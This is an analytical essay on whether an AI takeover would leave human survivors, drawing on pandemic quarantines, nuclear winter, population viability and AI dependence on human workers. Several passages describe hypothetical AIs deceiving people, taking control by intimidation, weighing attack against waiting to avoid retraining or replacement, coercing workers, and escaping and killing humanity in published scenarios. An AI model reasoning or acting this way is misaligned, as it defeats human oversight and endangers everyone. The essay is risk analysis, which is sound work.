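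Distance alone protected almost nobody from the 1918 influenza pandemic. Ships carried the disease to nearly every inhabited island in the South Pacific, and McLeod and colleagues could identify only one area with no reported arrival between 1918 and 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. Some places that were not remote stayed nearly free of influenza by restricting contact with outsiders. *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic* describes six American communities that each had at most one influenza death while their restrictions were in force during the deadly second wave. They included a mountain town in Colorado, but also Princeton University and a school for the blind in Pittsburgh.

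During the 1918–1920 influenza pandemic, isolation protected some Alaskan communities and failed to protect others. Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund (2025), in *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*, searched old newspapers and death certificates and found eight local districts with no deaths from influenza or pneumonia in the first wave. These districts were not especially hard to reach, since sled roads, trails and railways connected them to infected towns. They restricted travel, set up quarantine stations and posted armed guards on the trails. Cape Nome quarantined the passengers of the season's last steamship, but lifted the quarantine after a few days when none of them showed symptoms. It then lost 334 people, or 8.5% of its population. In some other Alaskan communities, more than 90% of people died.

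That last figure points to a danger of isolation that the argument from remote places tends to leave out. People who are seldom exposed to diseases have little immunity when one arrives, and in a small community almost all the adults may fall ill at once, leaving nobody to fetch food or care for the sick. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* describes how measles killed up to a quarter of the population when it first reached islands such as Fiji and Rotuma. In terms of the formula, isolation reduces *a* and can increase *f*. If a disease killed nearly everyone it infected, the increase in *f* would hardly matter, and remote people would be better off than others for as long as they kept the disease out.

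The quarantines of 1918 mostly just delayed influenza. It reached Australia within months, Tasmania in August 1919 and New Caledonia in 1921. By then it may have become milder, though McLeod and colleagues say good data for this explanation are lacking. Delay is enough to save people if the disease dies out or weakens in the meantime, but not if an attacker can reintroduce it.

The successful quarantines also depended on warning. Alaska's government heard in September 1918 that influenza was spreading across the United States, weeks before the territory's first cases. According to *Back to the Future*, most countries that tried to stop influenza at their ports failed, often because the virus was already inside or because infected travellers felt well when they landed. RAND's condition that an AI must be able to conceal its actions is therefore closely connected to the problem of reaching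 isolated people, because the longer people are unaware of a threat, the fewer of them will have isolated themselves in time.

### What COVID-19 adds

COVID-19 was another test of isolation, this time in a world with air travel. Antarctica stayed free of the virus longer than any other continent, for most of 2020. National Antarctic programmes cut their operations, quarantined new staff and tested them before departure. *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people* reports that 36 people tested positive at a Chilean base on 22 December. People carried the virus there despite these precautions because the stations still needed supplies and replacement staff.

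In the Peruvian Amazon it took much less time. *COVID-19 contagion across remote communities in tropical forests* (Takasaki, Abizaid and Coomes, 2022) reports telephone surveys of 435 communities that have no road access and rely on boats. These communities are on average 261 kilometres by river from the nearest city, and the farthest is almost 900. Within three months, 91% had a first case, counting suspected cases because few places could test. Distance delayed the virus but did not stop it. Indigenous communities, on average more than twice as far away as the others, were infected later, but the difference had disappeared by July. In 82% of communities, people had travelled to a city or district capital to collect government cash payments, which seems to have helped the virus spread. It spread more slowly where the authorities kept public boats from running.

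A village can have a first case without everyone there catching the disease, let alone dying. *Epidemiological Analysis of COVID-19 Cases in Native Amazonian Communities from Peru* found about 64 reported cases per 1,000 inhabitants in a badly affected area, with a death rate under 1%. Villagers would presumably also have stayed at home if they had known that a trip to town meant certain death. The 91% figure therefore shows how easily a virus can reach remote places, but is poor evidence about how many people there would survive something far deadlier.

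These communities were also much less isolated than the uncontacted tribes the forecasters had in mind. *Under-Reporting of COVID-19 Cases Among Indigenous Peoples in Brazil* mentions more than 100 Indigenous groups that live in voluntary isolation or have only recently had contact with outsiders, but this count doesn't show how many people are in them. If a hundred groups averaged 50 people each, they would total 5,000, exactly the tournament's threshold, and the recently contacted ones would not be out of reach. One tournament team estimated that there are ten thousand uncontacted people, which leaves some margin above the threshold, but not much. The case for survivors is stronger if it also includes the far larger number of people who could isolate themselves in an emergency.

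Whole countries isolated themselves in 2020, though this had looked unlikely after the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* noted that airlines by then served all of these territories except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and concluded that timely quarantine was unrealistic for most. But governments can stop flights. Jehn and colleagues cite research that found 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people in island jurisdictions during the COVID-19 pandemic and 194.3 elsewhere, even though the islands generally appeared less prepared. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than in normal years, while those that didn't try had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000.

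Some researchers therefore propose that islands should prepare in advance to serve as refuges. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked 20 island states with populations above 250,000 by how suitable they were for ensuring humanity's survival. After COVID-19 began, they found support for the idea in how well islands had done, though they thought even the best candidates had persistent weaknesses (*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*). A single successful refuge of this size would hold at least 50 times as many people as the tournament's threshold.

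### Islands in a nuclear winter

A nuclear winter is the cold period that could follow a nuclear war. Burning cities would send smoke into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. The smoke would spread around the globe and block sunlight for years, as *Public health and nuclear winter* explains. Hunger would be the main danger to people far from the explosions.

Research on which places would best survive a nuclear winter supports RAND's conclusion that some people would live. No country in the Southern Hemisphere has nuclear weapons, and the cooling would be worst in the north. Islands would also have steadier temperatures because oceans hold heat. Jehn and colleagues cite work that gives Australia, New Zealand and Iceland the best prospects among islands, since they could grow enough food for their own people. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands produce a large surplus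 of food but have little manufacturing, so they would struggle to maintain an industrial society without trade. That weakness matters less for the question of extinction, because people can survive without industry if they have enough to eat.

Even the countries thought most likely to survive have weaknesses. Australia's alliance with the United States might make it a target. New Zealand's farms and transport depend heavily on imports. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculated that New Zealand's frost-resistant crops could not feed the whole population after a nuclear war at current production levels. The country would have to grow more of them, use greenhouses and its warmest regions for other crops, or rely on grazing animals. But if only one in a hundred of New Zealand's roughly five million people lived through the nuclear winter,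 50,000 would be left, ten times the tournament's threshold for extinction.

Jehn and colleagues conclude more broadly that no place on Earth is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe they considered, but they define resilience as a society's capacity to maintain its critical functions and its people's welfare. A country can fall far short of that standard and still have millions of inhabitants. They also caution that their choice of countries is illustrative, not a ranking, because they inferred some of the countries themselves and others probably fit their criteria about as well.

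None of these studies considered an attacker who wanted to kill everyone. Remote islands are safer in a nuclear war because the countries fighting it would have no reason to bomb them, and the 1918 influenza could not target the places that had kept it out. Historical experience is a good guide to what would happen if an AI killed most people as a means to something else and then left the rest alone, but it tells us much less about an AI that also tried to kill the survivors in New Zealand.

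### Combined and repeated attacks

RAND examined its three dangers mainly one at a time, but recognised that a capable adversary might combine them. In that case, no single attack would have to reach everyone. If two independent attacks each left 1% of people alive, together they would leave 0.01%, or 820,000 people. A third such attack would leave 8,200.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the attacks are independent. Many survivors of the first attack will have lived because they were far away, well hidden or self-sufficient, and the same qualities may protect them from the next one. If 820,000 people live where none of the attacks can reach, no number of attacks of those kinds will bring the population below 820,000.

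The safest places differ from one danger to another. Jehn and colleagues found that a feature that protects a place from one catastrophe often makes it more vulnerable to another. An island can close its borders to a disease, but it is exposed to tsunamis and often relies on imported fuel and medicine. A large industrial base helps a country adapt to some catastrophes, while dependence on technology makes others worse. A combination of different disasters could therefore leave fewer refuges than any one of them alone, and how many fewer is unclear.

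The survivors might also die later. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, accepts that there could be "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human population", because a small population in a collapsed society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. An AI that was still running could also attack them again, with no particular need to hurry. This weakens the reassurance that people usually take from the report, because if the survivors would be that vulnerable, showing that some people would outlive a nuclear war does not rule out a risk of extinction.

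### Unknown technologies and an AI already in control

Critics of the RAND study have also questioned its choice of dangers. The hypothesis covered any tools an AI might have, but the researchers tested only three kinds, so they could show at most that those three would fail. The critics argue that an AI much more intelligent than people might use tools the researchers hadn't thought of, a possibility Team 338 had raised in the 2022 tournament.

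Some readers of this criticism objected that it rested on too many unsupported assumptions, that an AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should have described at least one strategy that would work. The objection is fair, because one can appeal to unknown technology to dismiss any obstacle, and doing so gives no indication of how likely an attack is to succeed. But failing to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists when the attacker is supposed to be better at thinking of methods than anyone alive. The criticism makes it hard to be confident that remote people are safe, but it does not show that they would die. How much weight it deserves depends on how far beyond human ability one expects the AI to be.

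The more damaging criticism is that an AI could take control before trying to kill everyone. In RAND's scenarios, it attacks while people still run the world, so it has to hide from them, deceive them and kill them all while they resist or flee. But conquerors rarely gain power by killing everybody. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of about nine million. An AI might similarly take control by showing that resistance was hopeless, or by persuading people not to resist at all. It could then kill them at any time and over as long a period as it liked. On this view, the difficulty of killing everyone at once is irrelevant, because the hard part is the takeover, which requires few deaths.

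One reader objected that this unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to means of causing extinction, and taking control would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping people out. The critics' side replied that control over a population does make killing it easier, even with simple technology, as the history of genocide shows. An AI in charge could set some people against others, and it might have billions of years to act. The reader did agree with the critics that RAND had probably overestimated how much further robots had to develop before an AI could use them to spread disease.

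The objection holds for nuclear weapons, since the number of warheads and the area of the world's farmland are the same whoever is in charge. In the other two scenarios, control removes many of the obstacles. An AI that rules the planet does not have to hide large-scale heating from international monitors. It could also prevent communities from isolating themselves, or take its time finding them afterwards. It would already meet one of RAND's four requirements, control of physical systems, and would no longer need another, the ability to deceive people. It would still need the ability to operate without human workers and the objective of causing human extinction.

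Control would make the last survivors easier to kill, but it may also give an AI less reason to kill them. An AI fighting for power has a reason to kill people who might stop it. Once it has won, a few thousand people on a remote island are no threat. The example of the Netherlands can be read this way too, since the German army stopped bombing when it got the surrender it wanted. The survivors would still be in danger if the AI wanted them dead as an end in itself, or if its use of the planet left them nowhere to live.

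## Could survivors in remote places last?

How long people could last after surviving an attack depends mostly on whether the AI is still running. An AI that attacked while it still needed human maintainers could shut itself down by accident. The survivors would then face hunger, disease and bad luck, but not a hostile AI. If the AI can maintain itself, they will share the planet with a machine economy that may keep growing.

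### The smallest population that can last

In conservation biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest population that is likely to survive. An estimate of its size means little without a stated time period and probability of survival.

Small populations die out for several reasons. Relatives have children together, and these children are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents and die young. Chance also matters more in a small group. In a band of 20 people, a run of baby boys or one lost fishing boat can leave too few women or too few providers, while in a town of 20,000 such accidents average out. Thinly spread people may also struggle to find partners, or helpers for hunting and childcare. Ecologists call the resulting fall in births an Allee effect.

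A common rule of thumb for the genetic problem, which *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* traces to Franklin, requires an effective population of 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. The effective population is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. According to the ConservationBytes blog post *We’re sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014), one effective individual corresponds on average to five to ten counted individuals, so the rule translates to 250 to 500 individuals in the short term and 2,500 to 5,000 in the long term.

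Other estimates come from simulations of people. *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations* (White, 2017) simulates individuals who marry, have children and die at rates based on studies of living hunter-gatherers. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports a similar simulation of a Mars colony. For wild species, *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (Brook, Traill and Bradshaw) uses simulations based on long-term counts, and *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) converts 30 years of published estimates to a common standard.

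| Estimate | Minimum size | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Mars colony model | 22 | Keeping at least 10 people for 28 years |
| White | About 150 | Hunter-gatherers lasting 400 years |
| Brook and colleagues | 1,377 | Median of 1,198 species, 90% chance of lasting 100 years |
| Traill and colleagues | 4,169 | Median of 212 species |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different risks. White's 150 people are safe from ordinary variation in births, deaths and sex ratio, but not necessarily from a drought or an epidemic. Traill, Brook and colleagues concluded in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* that populations need thousands of members, not hundreds, to have an acceptable chance of surviving swings in their environment. Flather (2011) replied that neither data nor theory supports a figure that applies to species in general. That criticism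 is important here because people can store food, build shelter and arrange marriages, so a median for other species may be a poor guide to human survival.

A population below the threshold can still survive. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and their numbers grew quickly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases. But their ancestors lived among much larger populations and traded with them, so the example is evidence about the genetic risks of having few founders, not about whether a small group could survive alone.

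A group's growth rate matters as much as its starting size. White describes an earlier model by Moore in which groups of 4 to 60 settlers always died out when fertility was low. When fertility was high, even groups of ten often grew rapidly if they survived the first few years.

### What happened to earlier small populations?

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that more recent evidence makes it unlikely that humanity came close to extinction after the Toba volcano erupted 74,000 years ago, though people used to cite the eruption as proof that our species had recovered from such a low point. Neanderthals are a better example of a small population lasting a long time. Genetic studies put their effective population at no more than 3,000 to 3,900 from about 400,000 years ago until shortly before they died out, about 40,000 years ago.

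Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, tested whether small numbers alone could explain the extinction. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, started with populations of 50 to 5,000, and ran each setting ten times, simulating 10,000 years each time. When they used the level of inbreeding damage that geneticists have estimated for people, only populations that started at 50 were at risk from inbreeding alone.

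Low numbers were much more dangerous when they also reduced births. The model calculates the share of women who have a child in a given year as

E = p₀ × N / (N + A),

where N is the population, A is the strength of the Allee effect, and p₀ is the share of women who would have a child if low numbers were no obstacle. Vaesen and colleagues set p₀ at 33%, or one birth every three years. For a population of 1,000, an A of 301 led to extinction in all ten runs. It lowers E to about 25%, so women have a child every four years instead of every three. Living hunter-gatherers have average birth intervals of between 2.3 and 5.4 years, which means that a fall in births well inside the normal human range can doom a population of 1,000 over 10,000 years.

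Nobody has measured A for humans, though, so the simulations show only how strong the effect would have to be. Survivors who understood the problem could also try to have more children. Without inbreeding or an Allee effect, populations in the same model grow by about 0.76% a year, which would turn 500 people into 5,000 in about 300 years.

### One group of 5,000 or fifty groups of 100

Suppose 5,000 people survive. If they all live on one island, they have plenty of possible partners and can support a few specialists, but a single epidemic or war could kill them all. If they live in fifty groups of 100 on different continents, most of the groups may fail, but no ordinary disaster will reach all of them.

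If each of the fifty groups has the same chance p of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all fifty die out is p⁵⁰. This is about 0.5% if p is 90%, and about 61% if p is 99%. Splitting up therefore protects far better when each group has a 10% chance of lasting than when each has a 1% chance.

Remote groups' chances of survival may not be independent, since a colder climate or a change in the air would affect all of them. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills everyone at once, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are.

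A group that never meets another also becomes more likely to die out with every generation, and a hundred people is fewer than White's model requires. Vaesen and colleagues point out that all the groups in a scattered population will very rarely have bad luck at the same time, but eventually they will.

Contact between groups would reduce this danger. White notes that many hunter-gatherers spend part of the year in camps of fewer than 35 people, which is too few to sustain themselves for many generations, so they find partners through a much wider network. Fifty groups that exchanged partners would have much of the genetic variety of a single population of 5,000, and it would still be hard for one disaster to reach them all. But contact could also spread disease, and uncontacted tribes survive partly by avoiding contact.

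### Would the survivors of a collapse recover?

Luisa Rodriguez examined this question in a 2020 essay funded by the Forethought Foundation. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests she may have spent more time on it than anyone else. She considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and asked whether the collapse of food, water and power systems would then lead to extinction within about a generation.

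Even in the worst of these cases, with 800,000 survivors, ruined infrastructure and a temporarily altered climate, she thought extinction fairly unlikely. So few people would have enormous stocks to live on. In theory even the scarcest supplies would last at least 50 years, and although many would spoil sooner, she expected them to give survivors more than a decade to learn to farm and fish. Survivors in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world, would need to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another band. (This ignores mountains and oceans, and assumes that the bands want to meet.)

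She also calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If the 800,000 survivors lived in 80 groups of 10,000 and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%. If each group had a 90% chance of dying out, which she considered the highest plausible figure, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000. Like the calculation for fifty groups, this assumes that whether one group dies out doesn't affect the chances of the others.

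Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000, even before counting damage to the climate or infrastructure. She put this threshold far above the 100 to 1,000 people she considered genetically sufficient because trouble growing food and random disasters could wipe out the remaining groups. The ten thousand uncontacted people that one tournament team counted on would be near the bottom of the 8,000 to 80,000 range.

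Those people have an advantage over most survivors, however, because they already know how to live where they are. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit around them did. Rodriguez replies that modern survivors would have knives, lighters and survival handbooks, and that one to two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers. Both points seem right, but a handbook is less useful to someone who is already starving.

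Survivors would probably lose industrial skills. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculates how many people a Mars colony needs by comparing the hours of work required for survival with the hours the settlers have available. A village on Earth would face the same limit if it tried to make its own medicines and engines. But it could give up making most of them and still have breathable air, which settlers on Mars would have to produce.

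Rodriguez called her work a first step and spent about an hour on whether 800,000 people could withstand natural disasters. One commenter argued that survivors might regain powerful weapons before they regained law and order, and that people who had lost almost everyone would fight for revenge as well as for food. Another feared that desperate people would eat wild plants and animals to extinction, leaving the land poorer than it was for prehistoric hunters. A third was more optimistic than Rodriguez about recovery, but thought the real danger of extinction lay in a future war with far larger arsenals, including drones that hunt down survivors. Rodriguez's estimates deliberately leave out a second catastrophe, which an AI that keeps running might cause.

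### How growth could kill people nobody had targeted

AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* compares an AI in control of the world to a technological civilisation whose industry doubles much faster than ours. Such growth could reach people in remote places without any attack on them:

1. Machines build mines, factories and power plants, which produce more machines.
2. This industry takes land. It would probably start with the most convenient sites, and an empty, sunny desert such as the Sahara is a convenient site for solar power.
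3. It takes sunlight. Panels on the ground shade crops, and collectors in space could intercept light before it reaches Earth.
4. It heats the planet, since nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat.
5. It changes the air, through pollution or on purpose, as in the tournament team's scenario of an AI that removes oxygen to prevent corrosion.
6. It uses up the surface itself. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research mention boiling the oceans and taking apart the biosphere, or even the planet, for energy and materials.

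Death could come at any step from the second onwards.

The fourth step can be quantified. People use roughly 620 exajoules of energy a year, an average of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts it over a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres and reflects about 30%, so it absorbs about 120,000 terawatts, 6,000 times what people use. Human energy use would have to double about 12.6 times, or log₂(6,000), to match this.

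The table compares an AI economy that starts at today's power use and doubles every year with one that doubles every 25 years. The slower rate is about 2.8% a year, similar to the growth of today's world economy.

| Power use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 terawatts | 1% | 5.9 | 6 years | 148 years |
| 12,000 terawatts | 10% | 9.2 | 9 years | 231 years |
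| 120,000 terawatts | 100% | 12.6 | 13 years | 314 years |

Heat would endanger people well before the last row of the table. Spread over Earth's surface, 1,200 terawatts is about 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the likely warming as 2.5 to 4°C. At 12,000 terawatts, simple scaling suggests 15 to 24°C of warming. The exact figure is unreliable so far outside normal conditions, but many places would become too hot for people to live in.

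This calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth, such as nuclear power or sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground add little heat because they mostly use light that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they are limited by land area. Land receives an average of roughly 180 watts of sunlight per square metre, so covering all 149 million square kilometres of it with 20%-efficient panels would produce about 5,400 terawatts. An AI economy would reach that limit after about eight doublings, with no land left for crops.

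The one-year doubling time is an assumption, and *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* gives no figure. Mines and power plants might take too long to build, or growth might move into space while Earth was still habitable. An AI would also want to keep its machines from overheating, though many machines can work at temperatures that kill people. Greenblatt adds that some AIs may not want rapid growth. But if several AIs hold power and only some of them want rapid growth, he expects it anyway unless they all agree on limits or the others fight to prevent it.

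### Does an AI need a reason to kill harmless people?

Forecasters who doubted that an AI would search every jungle village were probably right, but the AI's growth could kill remote people as a side effect, even if it had no motive to kill them. People in the Sahara would survive only if the AI stopped growing early or cared enough to leave room for them.

Even a small annual risk to survivors would also add up if the AI lasted indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the AI has a 0.1% chance of doing something that kills the last survivors. The chance that they have been killed would be about 5% after 50 years and 26% after 300 years, and it would eventually approach certainty if the annual risk never changed.

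However, unlimited time doesn't give an AI a reason to kill the survivors. Their annual risk of extinction could fall as the AI finished building or settled into a stable arrangement with them. If that risk started at 0.1% and halved every 20 years, the total chance of extinction would stay below 3% for ever. The lack of a deadline is therefore a weaker reason to expect extinction than the side effects of growth, unless the AI wants people dead.

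*Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* notes that an AI might ignore remote people only as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation. If so, survivors would have to stay few and poor to be safe, which would leave them vulnerable to inbreeding, bad luck and drought.

### How the answer depends on the date

The 2022 tournament asked about extinction by 2100. Greenblatt counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years. The table shows how much this difference in time limits matters. It assumes that an AI takes over in 2050, neither hunts remote people nor tries to spare them, and adds new heat to the planet at one of the two rates above.

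| Extinction counts until | AI stops working | AI economy doubles every year | AI economy doubles every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | Tens of thousands of survivors might last; a few thousand scattered people might not | Extreme heat by about 2060; remote people probably die | Power use has only quadrupled; remote people probably live |
| 2350 | Survivors have probably died out or begun to recover | Remote people are probably dead | Extreme heat by about 2280; remote people probably die |
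| No limit | Extinction comes eventually, but for other reasons | Remote people are dead unless growth stopped in time | Remote people are dead unless growth stopped in time |

If the AI stops working, extending the deadline from 2100 to 2350 adds little natural risk for a large and widespread population. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity, or less than 0.04% over 300 years. A few thousand survivors would be in much more danger. Baum has also objected that the estimate ignores the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

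Even without AI, the brightening sun will make Earth uninhabitable to animals within several billion years. Asking whether survivors could last indefinitely is therefore useful only if the question is about what the AI caused.

If the AI economy grew slowly, an AI could kill everyone in remote places in the 2280s, and a forecaster who correctly predicted this should still have answered "no" to the tournament's question. The date of the takeover also matters. If it happened in 2095 and the AI economy doubled every year, power use would reach only 640 terawatts by 2100, about half a percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

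## Would an AI that depends on human workers avoid killing them?

An AI economy can keep doubling only if machines do all the work, including building and repairing one another. People now do much of that work. An AI that killed them would soon lose its electricity and later its hardware, so it has a reason to keep them alive for as long as it needs them.

### What an AI needs people for

AI systems run on chips in data centres. People fuel and run the power stations that supply those data centres, repair the grid after storms, and replace failed servers and cooling equipment. Other people make the replacements. They mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with extremely complicated machines, and transport the materials and finished parts by ship and lorry.

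Nobody seems to have counted these workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. He adds that many of them have to be in particular places. For example, someone has to be in Chile to work a mine there, and someone has to climb the pole or get into the crawl space where a cable has broken.

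An AI also needs what these people know. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because it would have lost the thousands of specialists in Taiwan who understand the quirks of particular machines. An AI that killed those specialists would have the same problem unless it had already learned what they know.

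If most of these workers died within a few weeks, the power would probably fail first. Power stations that burn fuel would stop once deliveries ended, and nobody would repair faults in the grid. A data centre with its own solar panels and a large store of spare parts might last for years, but its chips would eventually wear out, with no factory to replace them. An AI could therefore survive much longer without chip makers than without electricians.

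This is why the four conditions for extinction that RAND's Vermeer listed in Scientific American include the ability to keep running without human maintainers. An AI without that ability could still kill most of humanity and then shut down, leaving survivors. Its dependence on workers would protect the majority only if it foresaw its own shutdown and would act to avoid it.

### A reason to wait

In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for when AIs would stop depending on humans. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely with the chips, power plants and robots it already had, even if every human died. AIs that killed everyone before that point would also destroy themselves. An AI that cares about what happens years from now therefore has a reason to wait, but only until it is self-sufficient.

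How strong the reason is depends on the risks of waiting. Let *s* be the chance that an AI gets what it wants, including its own survival, if it attacks now. Let *w* be the chance that it gets through a waiting period without people discovering, retraining or replacing it, and *p* the chance that an attack then succeeds. Waiting is the better plan when

w × p > s.

While an AI relies on tens of millions of workers, *s* is close to zero for any attack that would kill most people, so waiting makes sense even if the AI probably won't make it through the wait. As robots take over more of the work, *s* rises. If *w* is 50% and *p* is 90%, for example, the AI should attack once *s* passes 45%, which could happen well before robots do all the work. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has a much lower *w*, so it has less to gain from waiting.

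Dependence on human workers is a weaker obstacle to AI takeover than to extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical jobs for them, and that they could manipulate or coerce some people into building what the systems lacked.

Companies may automate the entire economy for commercial reasons, even if the expense and risk would deter most AIs from doing it just to do without people. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work because it will be faster and cheaper, with regulation and other obstacles adding no more than a couple of years once the technology is good enough. If she is right, people will end AI's dependence on human workers, and lose the protection it gives them, whatever the AI intends.

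### How soon could machines replace the workers?

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance of one existing within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their control software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A robot can dance more easily than it can pick something up without crushing it. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

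Lee's caution comes partly from watching simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk robots, wheeled boxes that travelled at four miles an hour, delivering lunches at a university in Virginia. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because the profit on a delivered lunch is small. They are a poor guide to chip factories, because AI companies badly want more chips and would pay for machines that produced them. But a self-sufficient AI would need the unprofitable jobs done too. If robots ran every chip factory but nobody had automated cable repair, the AI would still need people, at least until it found a way to do without the cables.

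In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) agrees with Cotra about hardware. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with hooks that have no sense of touch, so clumsy hands can do a lot under intelligent control. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation assumes that the robot keeps working, which Lee doubts. A robot that breaks down every week does about $5,000 worth of work between breakdowns, and it will never pay for itself if each repair costs more than that.

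Even with good designs, manufacturers would need time to build enough robots. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would reach a million a month in a little over ten years. Binder expects production to grow much faster once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

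Binder also estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. If robots did the work and factories reinvested their output, physical production would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The faster of the two growth rates used earlier for an AI economy therefore looks achievable, though Binder's calculation assumes that machines can already do all the necessary work.

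Rapid growth could begin while an AI still needed people. Binder points out that if humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. He means this as a reason not to worry about bottlenecks, but it also implies that the machine economy could become 20 times larger than today's and still stop if the workers died. Lee expects a similar arrangement, with specialised robots doing 95% to 99% of many jobs while a person carries parts to the machine or repairs it. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could take over the remaining tasks, and that a very intelligent AI might skip robots by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give that second route a very low probability.

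Expertise may stop protecting people before physical labour does. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people cheaply. He doubts they would put up with it. If they did, the AI would need only people who could follow instructions, not any particular engineer.

### Two published scenarios

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In one, the United States and China race to build better AI, and everyone dies. In that ending, an AI called Agent-5 could perhaps seize power in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps working within the existing political system.

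In 2028 Agent-5 also needs human labour. The United States and China set up special zones for new factories, and workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere move there for high pay. Agent-5 gives them detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. The zones would double their output in about a year even without outside help, but trade with the human economy speeds their growth, so people remain valuable for a while after the machines could have managed alone. AI 2027 bases the one-year figure partly on car factories, which take less than a year to produce their own weight in cars, and broadly agrees with an analysis by the research organisation Forethought.

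In the AI 2027 scenario, people have realised by late 2029 that they are obsolete outside a few niche industries. By then the American and Chinese AIs have agreed on a joint successor, which does not kill anyone immediately because it can improve its chances by gathering more power first. In 2030 it runs out of room and builds around people for about three months. It then decides that they are in the way and kills most of them within hours using biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines. The AI needed human workers for about two years, and they survived for several months after it stopped needing them. The summary on the AI 2027 website gives a simpler sequence, in which the AI kills all humans once it has enough robots and then continues industrialising.

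Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, tell a different story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it and finds that military laboratories it cannot reach may build a rival. It wants to weaken human control without losing the power supply, data centres and factories that people run, so it causes a pandemic of a disease whose treatment depends on the AI's computing, which lets it choose whom to save.

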